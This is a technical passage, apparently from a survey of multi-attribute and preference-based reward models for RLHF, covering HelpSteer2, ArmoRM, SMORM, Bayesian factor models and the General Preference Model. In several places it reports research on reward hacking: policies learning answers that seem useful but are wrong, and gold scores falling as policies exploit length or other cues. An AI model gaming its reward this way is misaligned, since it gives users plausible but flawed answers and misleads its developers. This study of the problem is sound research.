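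The new data still produced a much better reward model. Two reward models were trained from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and the one trained on HelpSteer scored 66.1% on RewardBench, while the one trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. Both datasets use the same five attributes and the same scale, so the gain came from other changes, such as more raters per answer, more varied answers and more realistic prompts.

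### Training on ratings and on pairs

Ratings allow a different kind of training from pairs. The HelpSteer2 reward model outputs five numbers at the end of each answer, and training minimizes their average squared distance from the human ratings:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(r_k(x,y) - h_k\big)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the model's output for attribute $k$ and $h_k$ is the human rating. This is ordinary regression, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the gap between two scores.

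Suppose raters give two answers to one prompt 4 and 0 for helpfulness, and two answers to another prompt 3 and 2. If the only label is which answer won, the two cases look the same. Now suppose a reward model scores the better answer 3.5 and the worse one 2.5 in both cases:

| Human ratings | Bradley-Terry loss | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.31 | 6.5 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.31 | 0.5 |

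Regression strongly widens the gap in the first case. In the second, the gap is already right, so regression only lowers both scores by half a point. Bradley-Terry training widens both gaps by the same amount and never corrects the overall level of the scores.

The level matters when someone compares answers to different prompts, for example to select the best ones from a large collection for further training. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* by training small reward models on HelpSteer2, some by regression on the helpfulness ratings and others by Bradley-Terry on preferences for the same answers. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two kinds ranked answers to the same prompt about equally well (68.1% and 66.8% of pairs correct, a difference that could be due to chance). When each model selected the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts, average helpfulness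 was 3.22 for the regression models' choices and 3.04 for the Bradley-Terry models', compared with 2.83 for random selection. Regression on the gaps alone reached 3.16, so the level accounts for about a third of the regression models' advantage over Bradley-Terry, and the size of the gaps probably explains much of the rest.

GRPO would discard the information about level when it subtracts the group's average reward. In a preliminary experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained policies on data selected with and without the level and detected no difference, so they did not show that better selection leads to a better policy.

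### How far the ratings overlap

To help show whether the attributes are distinct, the table below gives each one's correlation with helpfulness in the two datasets. The last column gives the reliability of a single rater in HelpSteer2, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated by comparing one person's ratings with those of the others. A reliability of 1 would mean one person's rating contains no individual error.

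| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Reliability of one rater, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.63 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.26 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.31 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.44 |

Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so a straight-line prediction from correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness. Its typical error is about 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 4. If both ratings are rescaled to have the same spread, their average accounts for 97% of their combined variation and the difference between them for 3%, so the two scales amount to little more than one dimension.

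The first HelpSteer dataset leads to a similar conclusion. Wang and colleagues reported that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explain 73.0% of the variation in its helpfulness ratings, and took this as support for their choice of attributes. But correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness), so the other three add only 0.3 percentage points.

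The other attributes correlate less with helpfulness, for different reasons. Almost all answers in HelpSteer2 are coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, so coherence varies too little to affect helpfulness much. Noise in the coherence ratings lowers the correlation further. Coherence might matter much more if a policy began to write nonsense during training.

An answer's complexity rating depends mostly on the prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found a correlation of 0.65 between the complexity ratings of two answers to the same prompt, compared with −0.08 for their helpfulness ratings. Complexity therefore does little to distinguish between answers to the same prompt, which are the ones reinforcement learning compares.

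Verbosity looks like a separate dimension, with a correlation of 0.060, but people may still care about length. A correlation measures only a straight-line relationship, so it would also be near zero if raters disliked answers that were too short or too long.

### Real dependence or one impression

Correctness and helpfulness ratings could be correlated because a wrong answer is rarely useful. The definition of correctness also includes having all the relevant facts, so an answer that leaves out half of what the user asked for loses points on both scales. Or raters may form one impression of an answer and apply it to every scale, which psychologists call the halo effect. This could easily happen in HelpSteer2, where the same person rated an answer on all five attributes.

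The reliabilities in the table help to separate the two. Averaging three raters cancels some of their individual errors and raises a reliability of $\rho$ to

$$\frac{3\rho}{1 + 2\rho}$$

That gives reliabilities of 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.84 for correctness. If a rater's errors on the two scales were independent, the correlation between the averages could not exceed the square root of the product of these reliabilities, which is 0.83, even if true helpfulness and true correctness were identical. Using the much higher agreement that remained after all the filtering raises this limit only to about 0.92. The observed correlation of 0.943 is above both limits, so raters who score an answer too high on one scale must tend to score it too high on the other.

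Related errors don't necessarily come from a halo effect. A rater who misses the false claim about reheating rice will overrate the answer's correctness and then, reasonably, its helpfulness. A better test would assign each attribute to different raters, so that one person's mistake or general impression couldn't affect two scales. Raters clearly didn't give every attribute the same score, or verbosity would have a higher correlation. But neither end of the verbosity scale is the good one, so a favorable impression wouldn't push the rating in a particular direction, and verbosity's correlation is little evidence about a halo on the other scales.

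### Helpfulness alone against all five attributes

If correctness and helpfulness are nearly the same, training on all five attributes may be no better than training on helpfulness alone. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) tested this as part of a wider comparison of ratings and pairwise preferences. Earlier comparisons used different prompts or answers for the two methods, or converted ratings into preferences. For this study, raters also compared the two answers to each HelpSteer2 prompt, so that both methods could use the same prompts and answers.

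The raters had to choose the better answer, say whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and explain why in writing. They could reject both answers but could not declare a tie. Raters were told to consider first whether an answer followed the prompt's instructions, then its correctness, formatting and clarity. There were 7,118 pairs left after the removal of those on which raters disagreed too much or had no clear overall preference.

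The comparisons matched the ratings closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of preference and the difference in helpfulness. They also added detail, since raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

The team tried two ways of using the strength of preference in Bradley-Terry training. With $m$ equal to 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better, the losses are

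$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l - m\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -m\log\sigma\big(r_w - r_l\big)$$

The first trains the model toward a gap of at least $m$. The second, which the team introduced, gives strong preferences more weight. If the preferred response scores 1 point higher and raters called it much better, the plain loss is 0.31, the first loss is 2.13 and the second is 0.94.

All the models below started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

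| Training signal | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings, all five attributes | 92.4% |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0% |
| Pairs, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Pairs, strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Pairs, strength as a weight | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted pairs | 93.7% |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1% |

Training on pairs worked about as well as training on ratings once the loss made good use of the strength of preference. Training on helpfulness alone worked slightly better than training on all five attributes. For the model in the last row, the weights were moved further in the direction that the second stage of training had already moved them. That model had the highest score on the public RewardBench ranking on October 1, 2024.

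The way the weights were chosen gave the five-attribute model an advantage. RewardBench needs a single score, so the team combined the five outputs in a weighted sum, using the weights that did best on RewardBench itself. They searched weights from −1 to 1 for each attribute, which includes using only the helpfulness output, so a poor choice of weights within that range can't explain the lower accuracy. Either training on the other four ratings made the model slightly worse, or the 0.6-point difference is noise. The five-attribute model was better on the part of RewardBench with the hardest chat questions, 85.5% to 84.2%, and worse on the other three parts.

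Combining ratings with pairs improved accuracy more than adding attributes did. Training on ratings first and pairs second gave 93.7%, while the reverse order gave only 92.2%. The gain came from the new judgments rather than the new loss. When the team converted the old ratings into pairs for the second stage, accuracy was 92.9%, no better than with helpfulness ratings alone. A few dozen of the prompts resembled prompts in RewardBench, and removing them lowered the combined model's accuracy to 93.3%.

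Training on the raters' written reasons did not improve accuracy. A model trained to write a reason before naming the better answer got 88.1%, while one trained to name only the winner got 90.0%. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 examples and let raters write in any form they liked. The reasons are still useful evidence of what raters noticed. A language model classified 61% of them as discussing correctness, 30% coherence, 24% verbosity and 8% complexity. Verbosity came up this often even though verbosity ratings barely correlate with helpfulness, perhaps partly because the instructions told raters to prefer the shorter answer when two were otherwise tied.

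### Accuracy on a benchmark and behavior after training

The result for helpfulness alone is strong evidence that the other four ratings add little to a reward model's ability to pick the better answer. They might still help when a policy is trained against the reward model. Wang and colleagues don't report training a policy against either of the two models, and Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to a policy's quality.

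Other choices had far larger effects on the policy. The team used the 94.1% reward model to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two algorithms, PPO and the older REINFORCE. In their REINFORCE setup, the policy writes four answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. On Arena-Hard, the original model scored 55.7%, the PPO policy 58.6% and the REINFORCE policy 85.0%. The choice of algorithm may not explain all of the 26-point gap between the two policies, because REINFORCE also used four times as many answers in each training step.

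The closest thing to a test of five attributes is a PPO run with an earlier reward model trained on all five HelpSteer2 ratings. The resulting policy scored 49.3% on Arena-Hard, below the model it started from. Its answers averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with about 1,840 for the PPO policy trained with the newer reward model. But the earlier reward model was less accurate and started from Llama 3, while the newer one started from the same checkpoint as the policy. A reward model can fail just because it and the policy started from different checkpoints, so the number of attributes may have had nothing to do with the result.

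A correlation measured on existing answers can also weaken during training. Correctness and helpfulness agree in HelpSteer2 because the models that wrote the answers had not been trained to exploit this reward. A policy trained to raise helpfulness scores might learn to write answers that seem useful but are wrong. A separate correctness score could detect errors that the helpfulness score misses, but HelpSteer2's correctness ratings are poorly suited to this because they are nearly identical to the helpfulness ratings, contain related errors and train the same network. Both scores will probably be too high for the same wrong answers. The fact model in Fine-Grained RLHF is more likely to detect such errors because it checks each sentence against a source text.

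The case for a separate verbosity score is stronger, since verbosity ratings do carry different information. Wang and colleagues argued in *HelpSteer2* that learning to predict verbosity helps a reward model distinguish length from quality. A developer can also give the verbosity output a negative weight if answers become too long. The REINFORCE policy's answers were 27% longer than the original model's. The policy still did much better on a test that corrects for length, so the extra length may have been worthwhile, but a reward model with only a helpfulness output gives developers no direct way to limit length.

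### Choosing the attributes after training

SteerLM, the training method for which NVIDIA collected the first HelpSteer ratings, uses attributes without turning them into a reward. One model learns to predict the ratings, then labels a large set of existing answers. The policy learns to imitate those answers, with the attribute values added to each prompt. Users can then ask for an answer with, for example, high correctness and low verbosity. Wang and colleagues left out a further step, in which the policy writes new answers and trains on the good ones, because it brought little benefit.

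HelpSteer trained Llama 2 70B this way and normally asked it for the maximum score on all five attributes. The model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4. That was the best result at the time for an open model trained without data from a stronger one.

SteerLM lets users choose the trade-off between attributes when they run the model, as Roijers and colleagues recommend. A single helpfulness rating could not offer this choice, however well it predicts preferences. The control works best for attributes that the policy can easily vary, such as length, but requesting a correctness score of 4 can't supply facts that the policy hasn't learned.

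HelpSteer2 remains in use, often together with preference pairs. The reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski examined in 2026 included two from NVIDIA, each with more than 70 billion parameters, that combine Bradley-Terry training with regression on the HelpSteer2 attributes. Three others, from different developers, also had HelpSteer2 in their training data.

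## ArmoRM, which weighs nineteen scores by prompt

NVIDIA's five-attribute reward model combined its outputs with the same weights for every prompt. But people's priorities depend on the question, and safety matters more in an answer about explosives than in one about fractions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each answer 19 scores and sets their weights according to the prompt. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who built HelpSteer.)

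ArmoRM is designed to let people see why an answer scored well. For example, if 40% of a high score came from helpfulness and 60% from length, a developer could spot the bias toward length and change the weights.

### Nineteen scores from a frozen model

Wang and colleagues started from an existing Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama-3 8B. They removed the layer that produced its score and froze the rest, known as the backbone. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the backbone outputs a long list of numbers, $f(x,y)$, at the last token. A new linear layer turns this list into scores:

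$$r_i(x,y) = w_i^\top f(x,y), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 19$$

Training fits each $w_i$ by regression, as in HelpSteer2, to the ratings in eight data sets. Seven of them define the scores:

| Data set | Rated answers | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
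| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One general score |
| Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| OpenOrca | 13,000 | One score from a judge model |

The eighth dataset, with 2,400 answers to mathematics problems, adds ratings for UltraFeedback's instruction-following score. The team rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1, with safety ratings set to 0 for unsafe and 1 for safe. They kept the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback helpfulness scores separate because people had rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 had rated UltraFeedback, under different guidelines.

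An answer from one data set usually has no ratings for the other data sets' scores, so training skips the missing ratings. Because the backbone is frozen, the 19 scores share no trainable parameters, and fitting them together is the same as fitting 19 separate regressions. An ordinary processor can handle this, but no score can use information that is missing from the backbone's output.

### Subtracting verbosity

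Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores correlate strongly with verbosity. The network that sets the weights can't make them negative, so it couldn't cancel this bias by subtracting the verbosity score. They therefore subtract it beforehand:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}} \qquad \text{with } \lambda_i \text{ chosen so that} \qquad \mathrm{Corr}\big(r_i',\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\big) = 0$$

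They measure the correlation on UltraFeedback and use Spearman's version, which compares rankings. With the more common Pearson correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be the correlation between the two scores times the standard deviation of score $i$ divided by that of verbosity. If helpfulness and verbosity have equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.6, $\lambda$ is 0.6. The helpfulness score of a long answer with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity then drops to 0.26. A shorter answer with 0.7 and 0.4 drops to 0.46 and now ranks higher.

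This correction treats every link between verbosity and quality as bias, so it also penalizes longer answers that are better because they cover more of the question. It uses a predicted verbosity rating instead of actual length, and it guarantees zero correlation only across UltraFeedback as a whole. Longer answers could still have an advantage among answers to the same prompt, or among the answers of a policy trained against ArmoRM.

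### Setting the weights from the prompt

The design borrows from mixture-of-experts models, in which a small gating network decides how much each component contributes. ArmoRM's gating network has three hidden layers. Its input is the backbone's output at the end of the prompt, $f(x)$, and its output is 19 weights $g_i(x)$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$$

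The gating network learns to weight the scores for each prompt without any labeled weights. It trains on about a million preference pairs from ten data sets, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss multiplies the gap between two responses' overall scores by a number that is also learned. This number starts at 100, so at first a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 1 does in an ordinary reward model.

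This example uses invented weights and scores, and includes only three of the 19 scores. Suppose the gating network gives safety a weight of 0.7, helpfulness 0.2 and correctness 0.1 for a question about opening a neighbor's locked door. For a question about percentages, it gives safety 0.1, helpfulness 0.3 and correctness 0.6.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Correctness | Total with the lock weights | Total with the mathematics weights |
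|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: full instructions | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Lock: refusal with a suggestion to ask the neighbor | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Percentages: right answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Percentages: well-presented wrong answer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

The refusal scores higher than the instructions with the weights for the lock prompt, but would score lower with the weights for the mathematics prompt. The right answer to the percentages question scores higher with either set of weights, but its lead is five times as large with the mathematics weights.

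The weights depend only on the prompt, so two answers to the same question always get the same weights. This prevents an answer from raising its score by shifting the weights in its favor, but it also means the weights can't be adjusted for a danger that first appears in the answer. A question about how long cooked rice keeps looks harmless, so the gating network might give safety little weight, and the false claim about reheating would then lower the answer's score only slightly.

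For any single prompt, the total is still a weighted sum, so no weights from the gating network can give the vague but balanced advice about mold a higher total than both the dangerous instructions and the refusal. The total is also a linear function of the backbone's output, as in an ordinary reward model, but in ArmoRM that function changes from prompt to prompt.

### Results on RewardBench

Wang and colleagues compared ArmoRM with the Bradley-Terry reward model that supplied its backbone:

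| Part of RewardBench | Bradley-Terry | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Harder chat | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 97.3% |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| Overall | 83.6% | 89.0% |

ArmoRM came close to the 89.3% scored by a HelpSteer2 reward model with 340 billion parameters, and beat the 84.2% scored by GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. It gained most on reasoning and harder chat, and lost 2.5 points on ordinary chat.

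The comparison can't show which part of the design produced the gain, because the original reward model lacks ArmoRM's rated answers, verbosity correction, prompt-dependent weights and the million pairs used to train its gating network. Those pairs include 80,000 based on mathematical solutions with human labels for each step, which might explain much of the rise in the reasoning score. A useful control would train a new single-score layer on the same backbone and million pairs. Another would keep the 19 scores but give them fixed weights.

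Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy with ArmoRM, so their results don't show whether its scores hold up when a policy optimizes them.

Newer models of the same size score higher than ArmoRM. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArmoRM averages 90.8% on RewardBench without the older test sets, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B averages 93.1%.

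### Whether the safety score measures safety

ArmoRM's total is exactly the sum of 19 contributions. To use that breakdown as an explanation, a developer also has to know that each score measures what its name suggests.

Only one of the nineteen scores is about safety, and it is trained on 30,000 BeaverTails answers labeled safe or unsafe. It predicts how the BeaverTails annotators would label an answer, as far as a linear function of the frozen backbone's output can. BeaverTails deliberately includes offensive material to teach models which answers are safe. The safety score wasn't trained directly on ratings of code, mathematics or everyday advice, so it has to extrapolate on those subjects. ArmoRM's 92.2% on the safety part of RewardBench measures the accuracy of the total score, not of the safety score alone.

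A direct test would compare the safety score with new human safety labels on many kinds of prompts. It would also check that the score changes when an editor makes an answer dangerous and stays the same when the editor changes only the tone.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce MRMBench, a benchmark that tests reward models separately on harmlessness and on the five HelpSteer attributes. For each quality, they freeze the reward model, train a new linear classifier on its internal representation using roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labeled answers, and test the classifier on about 1,000 others. The benchmark's easy version has two labels, such as harmful and harmless, and its hard version has three.

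ArmoRM scored 76.6% on the easy version, seventh among 11 reward models with 8 billion parameters, and 64.0% on the hard version. The leader scored 80.6% and 68.9%. But these figures measure the backbone, because the new classifiers bypass ArmoRM's 19 scores. A Bradley-Terry reward model called FsfairX matched ArmoRM exactly on all six parts of the hard version. FsfairX probably supplied the frozen backbone, which would explain the match.

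The benchmark does offer evidence about what the backbone represents. The table shows accuracy on the easy version for ArmoRM, for a Llama 3 model without reward-model training, and for a small reward model called RM-Gemma-2B:

| Quality | ArmoRM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 83.2% | 77.1% | 54.5% |
| Helpfulness | 67.5% | 63.2% | 71.7% |
| Correctness | 69.8% | 61.8% | 74.5% |
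| Coherence | 68.8% | 62.8% | 72.5% |
| Complexity | 90.7% | 87.6% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 79.3% | 78.3% | 82.2% |

RM-Gemma-2B's results probably come from guessing the most common label every time. Another small reward model, built on a different language model, got the same six figures to within 0.2 points, which would be unlikely otherwise. If so, harmlessness is the only quality on which the classifier for ArmoRM clearly beat guessing. So ArmoRM's backbone represents some information about harm, much of which was probably present before any reward-model training. MRMBench doesn't test whether ArmoRM's safety score uses that information.

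Huo and colleagues also checked whether their benchmark predicts the quality of trained policies. They trained ten reward models and used PPO to train a policy against each. The policies' win rates correlated at 0.89 with the reward models' MRMBench scores, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench. However, the reward models differed only in their base model and the amount of training data, so the result may not extend to models with a different design, such as ArmoRM.

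### What the weights explain

The weights are also hard to interpret. Several of the 19 scores measure nearly the same thing, as the overlap between people's helpfulness and correctness ratings suggests. If two scores are almost equal, weights of 0.4 and 0.1 produce almost the same total as weights of 0.1 and 0.4. Training the gating network then does little to favor either pair, so a low weight on correctness doesn't show that correctness had little influence. The network also learns the weights that best predict people's recorded choices, and these may not match people's reasons for choosing.

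Huo and colleagues propose a way to explain existing reward models without named scores. They group labeled answers by quality and label, compute the center of each group in the reward model's internal representation, and measure how close a new answer is to each center. For example, the prompt "How to make a pipe bomb?" lands near the centers for harmlessness. During PPO, they discarded answers that were far from every center because they expected the reward to be unreliable there. The resulting policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random.

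That is good evidence that distance helps to identify unreliable rewards, but weaker evidence about what a reward depends on. Distance uses the whole representation, while the reward is a single linear function of it, so an answer can lie near the harmlessness centers even if harm has no effect on its reward.

### Training on pairs and ratings together

ArmoRM learns its scores from ratings and its weights from pairs, and neither step changes the backbone. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the backbone on both kinds of data at once. Their model, SMORM, has one output for overall preference and several for attributes. Training minimizes the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss on the pairs and the squared error on the ratings. The pairs and the ratings can come from different prompts and answers.

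They expected each task to offset the other's weakness. A model trained only on which answer won can rely on crude cues, which a policy can then exploit. Predicting ratings forces the backbone to represent finer differences in quality. Ratings are scarce but pairs are plentiful, so training on pairs should help the backbone tell good answers from bad ones and make the attribute scores more accurate.

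Zhang and colleagues support this with two theorems. The first relates the preference score $r_S$ to the average $r_M$ of the attribute scores:

$$r_M(x,y) \ge c\, r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

The constant $c$ is positive if the attribute ratings, taken together, tend to rise with the preference score. An answer with a high enough preference score then can't have a very low average attribute score, which would explain why the preference score works well alone. If $c$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the preference score is 6, the average must be at least 2. Four attributes at 2.5 and correctness at 0 would meet that bound, so a particular attribute can still be very low. The bound is also weak if $\varepsilon$ is large. The proof treats the backbone's output as given, so the same bound would hold for two outputs fitted separately on a frozen backbone.

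The second theorem addresses the benefit of joint training more directly. It assumes, among other things, a shared backbone that can fit both tasks. Under these assumptions, and with enough data, training on both tasks gives each output a lower expected squared error than training on one alone. In effect, each data set adds information about the parts of the model that both outputs use.

### Policies on unfamiliar prompts

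Zhang and colleagues tested policies, which the ArmoRM paper did not do. They trained reward models on about 80,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, plus the HelpSteer2 ratings of answers that also appear in those pairs. They then used prompts from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, for PPO and for best-of-n selection with $n$ up to 405. The policy and the reward models were based on Gemma 2B. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback served as the gold model, as in the over-optimization experiments of Gao and colleagues.

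The rival methods each failed at least one test. With ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, the gold score fell during PPO. ArmoRM's verbosity correction also targets length, so it may have the same problem, although the two methods work differently. With GRM, which also trains the reward model to generate text, the gold score rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n as $n$ grew. Averaging separately trained preference and attribute models gave steady gains, but did worse than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model in best-of-n. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak attribute model.

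SMORM had the highest gold scores in both tests, and its preference score alone did about as well as the average of all its outputs. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model is therefore a close comparison, since it also produces a single preference score but wasn't trained on ratings. The separately trained pair used both kinds of data but didn't share a backbone, so SMORM's lead over it suggests that sharing the backbone helped.

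When the reward models were built on the larger Mistral 7B, the ordinary reward model and GRM showed no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts. SMORM still did better, but there was less reward hacking for it to prevent. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold scores aren't human judgments.

The experiment adds to the evidence from HelpSteer2, where five ratings did no better than helpfulness alone on RewardBench. It shows that ratings can help a policy even when the policy isn't given the attribute scores. But Zhang and colleagues didn't report a version trained only on the helpfulness ratings in these tests, so a single measure of how good each answer is may be enough to produce the benefit.

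Joint training also improved accuracy. With Mistral 7B, 40,000 pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, the average of the attribute scores reached 79.9% on RewardBench, compared with 66.0% for a model trained only on the ratings. Averaging is a crude way to combine the attributes because it counts verbosity and complexity as good qualities. With a gating network like ArmoRM's, an 8-billion-parameter SMORM scored 90.4%, the same score that Zhang and colleagues list for ArmoRM. It used about 20,000 rated answers and 80,000 pairs, which together are about a sixteenth of ArmoRM's data.

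### Factors without names

Duan and colleagues drop the named attributes altogether. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model learns its own factors from preference pairs, with no ratings. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} \theta_k(x,y)\, \Phi_k, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0,\ \Phi_k \ge 0$$

where $\theta_k$ measures how strongly an answer shows factor $k$, and $\Phi_k$ is the factor's weight. The weights are the same for every prompt, unlike ArmoRM's. The model treats both quantities as uncertain, and its prior assumptions push most of them toward zero, so each answer should activate only a few factors and only a few factors should carry much weight.

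Suppose the better of two answers activates two factors at 3 and 1, and the worse answer activates them at 1 and 4, because the second factor responds to length. With both weights at 1, the worse answer wins, 5 to 4. If training lowers the second weight to 0, the better answer wins, 3 to 1. Duan and colleagues report that the weights correct this kind of mistake in 25.5% of their test pairs. In another 64.9%, the factors already favor the right answer and the weights widen its lead.

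This model became less sensitive to length without being explicitly trained to ignore it. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.123 for the new one. ArmoRM needs a verbosity score to make its correction, while this method could in principle suppress a bias that nobody has identified. It still depends on the preference data, and if raters consistently reward a superficial feature, nothing in training would push the model to give that feature a low weight.

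The method raised the Skywork reward model's RewardBench accuracy only from 93.1% to 93.6%. Duan and colleagues then used the resulting reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with PPO. On 50 pairs of answers, two human experts preferred the trained policy 51% of the time on average and the original model 31%. Because the comparison was with the model before PPO, it shows that the training helped, but not that the factors were responsible.

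Duan and colleagues named the factors only afterward, by having GPT-5 describe the most heavily weighted ones from the answers associated with them. A description can fit those answers but not others, so it needs the same kind of check as ArmoRM's safety score. Here, that means testing whether the description correctly predicts which new answers will activate the factor.

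## The General Preference Model and preferences no single score can rank

ArmoRM and most other reward models with several outputs still end in one total for each answer, and totals always rank answers from best to worst. A group's preferences may have no such ranking, even when every member is consistent. Suppose three raters each rank three answers to the question about cooked rice:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
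|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority preferences of these three raters form a cycle, so they are intransitive and violate one of the axioms behind a scalar reward.

Single scores cannot reproduce the three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 2 to 1 majority requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps would have to add up to about 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

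### Comparing vectors instead of scores

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced the General Preference Model, which can represent a cycle. (They are a different team from the one that built SMORM.) The model gives each answer a vector, meaning a list of numbers, and computes a score for each pair of answers from their two vectors. In the smallest version, each vector has two numbers, and the score for answer $i$ against answer $j$ is

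$$s(i \succ j) = \langle R v_i, v_j \rangle = a_i b_j - b_i a_j, \qquad R = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

where $v_i = (a_i, b_i)$. The matrix $R$ rotates the first vector by 90 degrees, and the angle brackets multiply matching entries and add the results. The chance that people prefer $i$ is $\sigma(s)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model. $R$ is skew-symmetric, which means that swapping the two answers only changes the sign of the score. The two probabilities therefore always add up to 1. Models that read both answers together often lack this property, so their verdict can depend on which answer comes first.

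If the vectors have length 1, the score is the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second. To represent the cycle, place the three answers 120 degrees apart on a circle:

$$v_A = (1,\, 0), \qquad v_B = (-0.5,\, 0.866), \qquad v_C = (-0.5,\, -0.866)$$

The score for A against B is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. The scores for B against C and C against A are also 0.866, so each answer beats the next with probability 0.70. The full model has weights that can multiply these scores by 0.8, which would reproduce the 2 to 1 majorities exactly.

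The Bradley-Terry model is the special case where the second number is 1 for every answer. The score then becomes $a_i - a_j$, the difference between the two answers' individual scores.

Larger versions use several pairs of numbers, compute a score for each pair, and add these scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough pairs, the model can represent any pattern of preferences among a finite set of answers. Training needs only ordinary preference data, and nobody has to name the dimensions. The model also reads each answer only once, so ten answers take ten readings, while a model that reads answers two at a time needs 45 comparisons to cover every pairing.

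To test the model on cycles, the team used UltraFeedback's ratings for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and instruction following. They selected answers whose rankings form a cycle when the criterion changes from one pair to the next, and labeled each pair by the criterion used for it. On all four resulting data sets, the General Preference Model predicted 100% of the labels, while a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in such a cycle right, or 66.7%.

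This shows that the model can learn a cycle, but the cycles were artificial. The reward models' input didn't include which criterion applied to which pair. A developer who kept a separate score for each criterion would find no cycle, because the ratings on any one criterion form an ordinary ranking. Zhang and colleagues also give examples of cycles that occur without a change of criterion.

The model also scored higher than Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, with 82.3% against 74.9% when both started from a 2-billion-parameter model, and 91.9% against 90.6% at 8 billion parameters. RewardBench has only two answers per prompt and so can't contain a cycle, which means the gain must come from something other than handling cycles, such as the more flexible output layer.

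The results for trained policies were mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an LLM judge compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and a length-controlled score corrects for the judge's tendency to favor long answers. After three rounds of training with the team's own method and 8-billion-parameter reward models, the policy trained with the General Preference Model had a higher raw win rate than the Bradley-Terry policy (41.5% to 38.6%) but a lower length-controlled one (39.0% to 40.4%), and its answers were 65% longer. The General Preference Model's policies also had lower length-controlled win rates in the other three combinations of method and reward model size that the team tried.

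### Using the vectors in reinforcement learning

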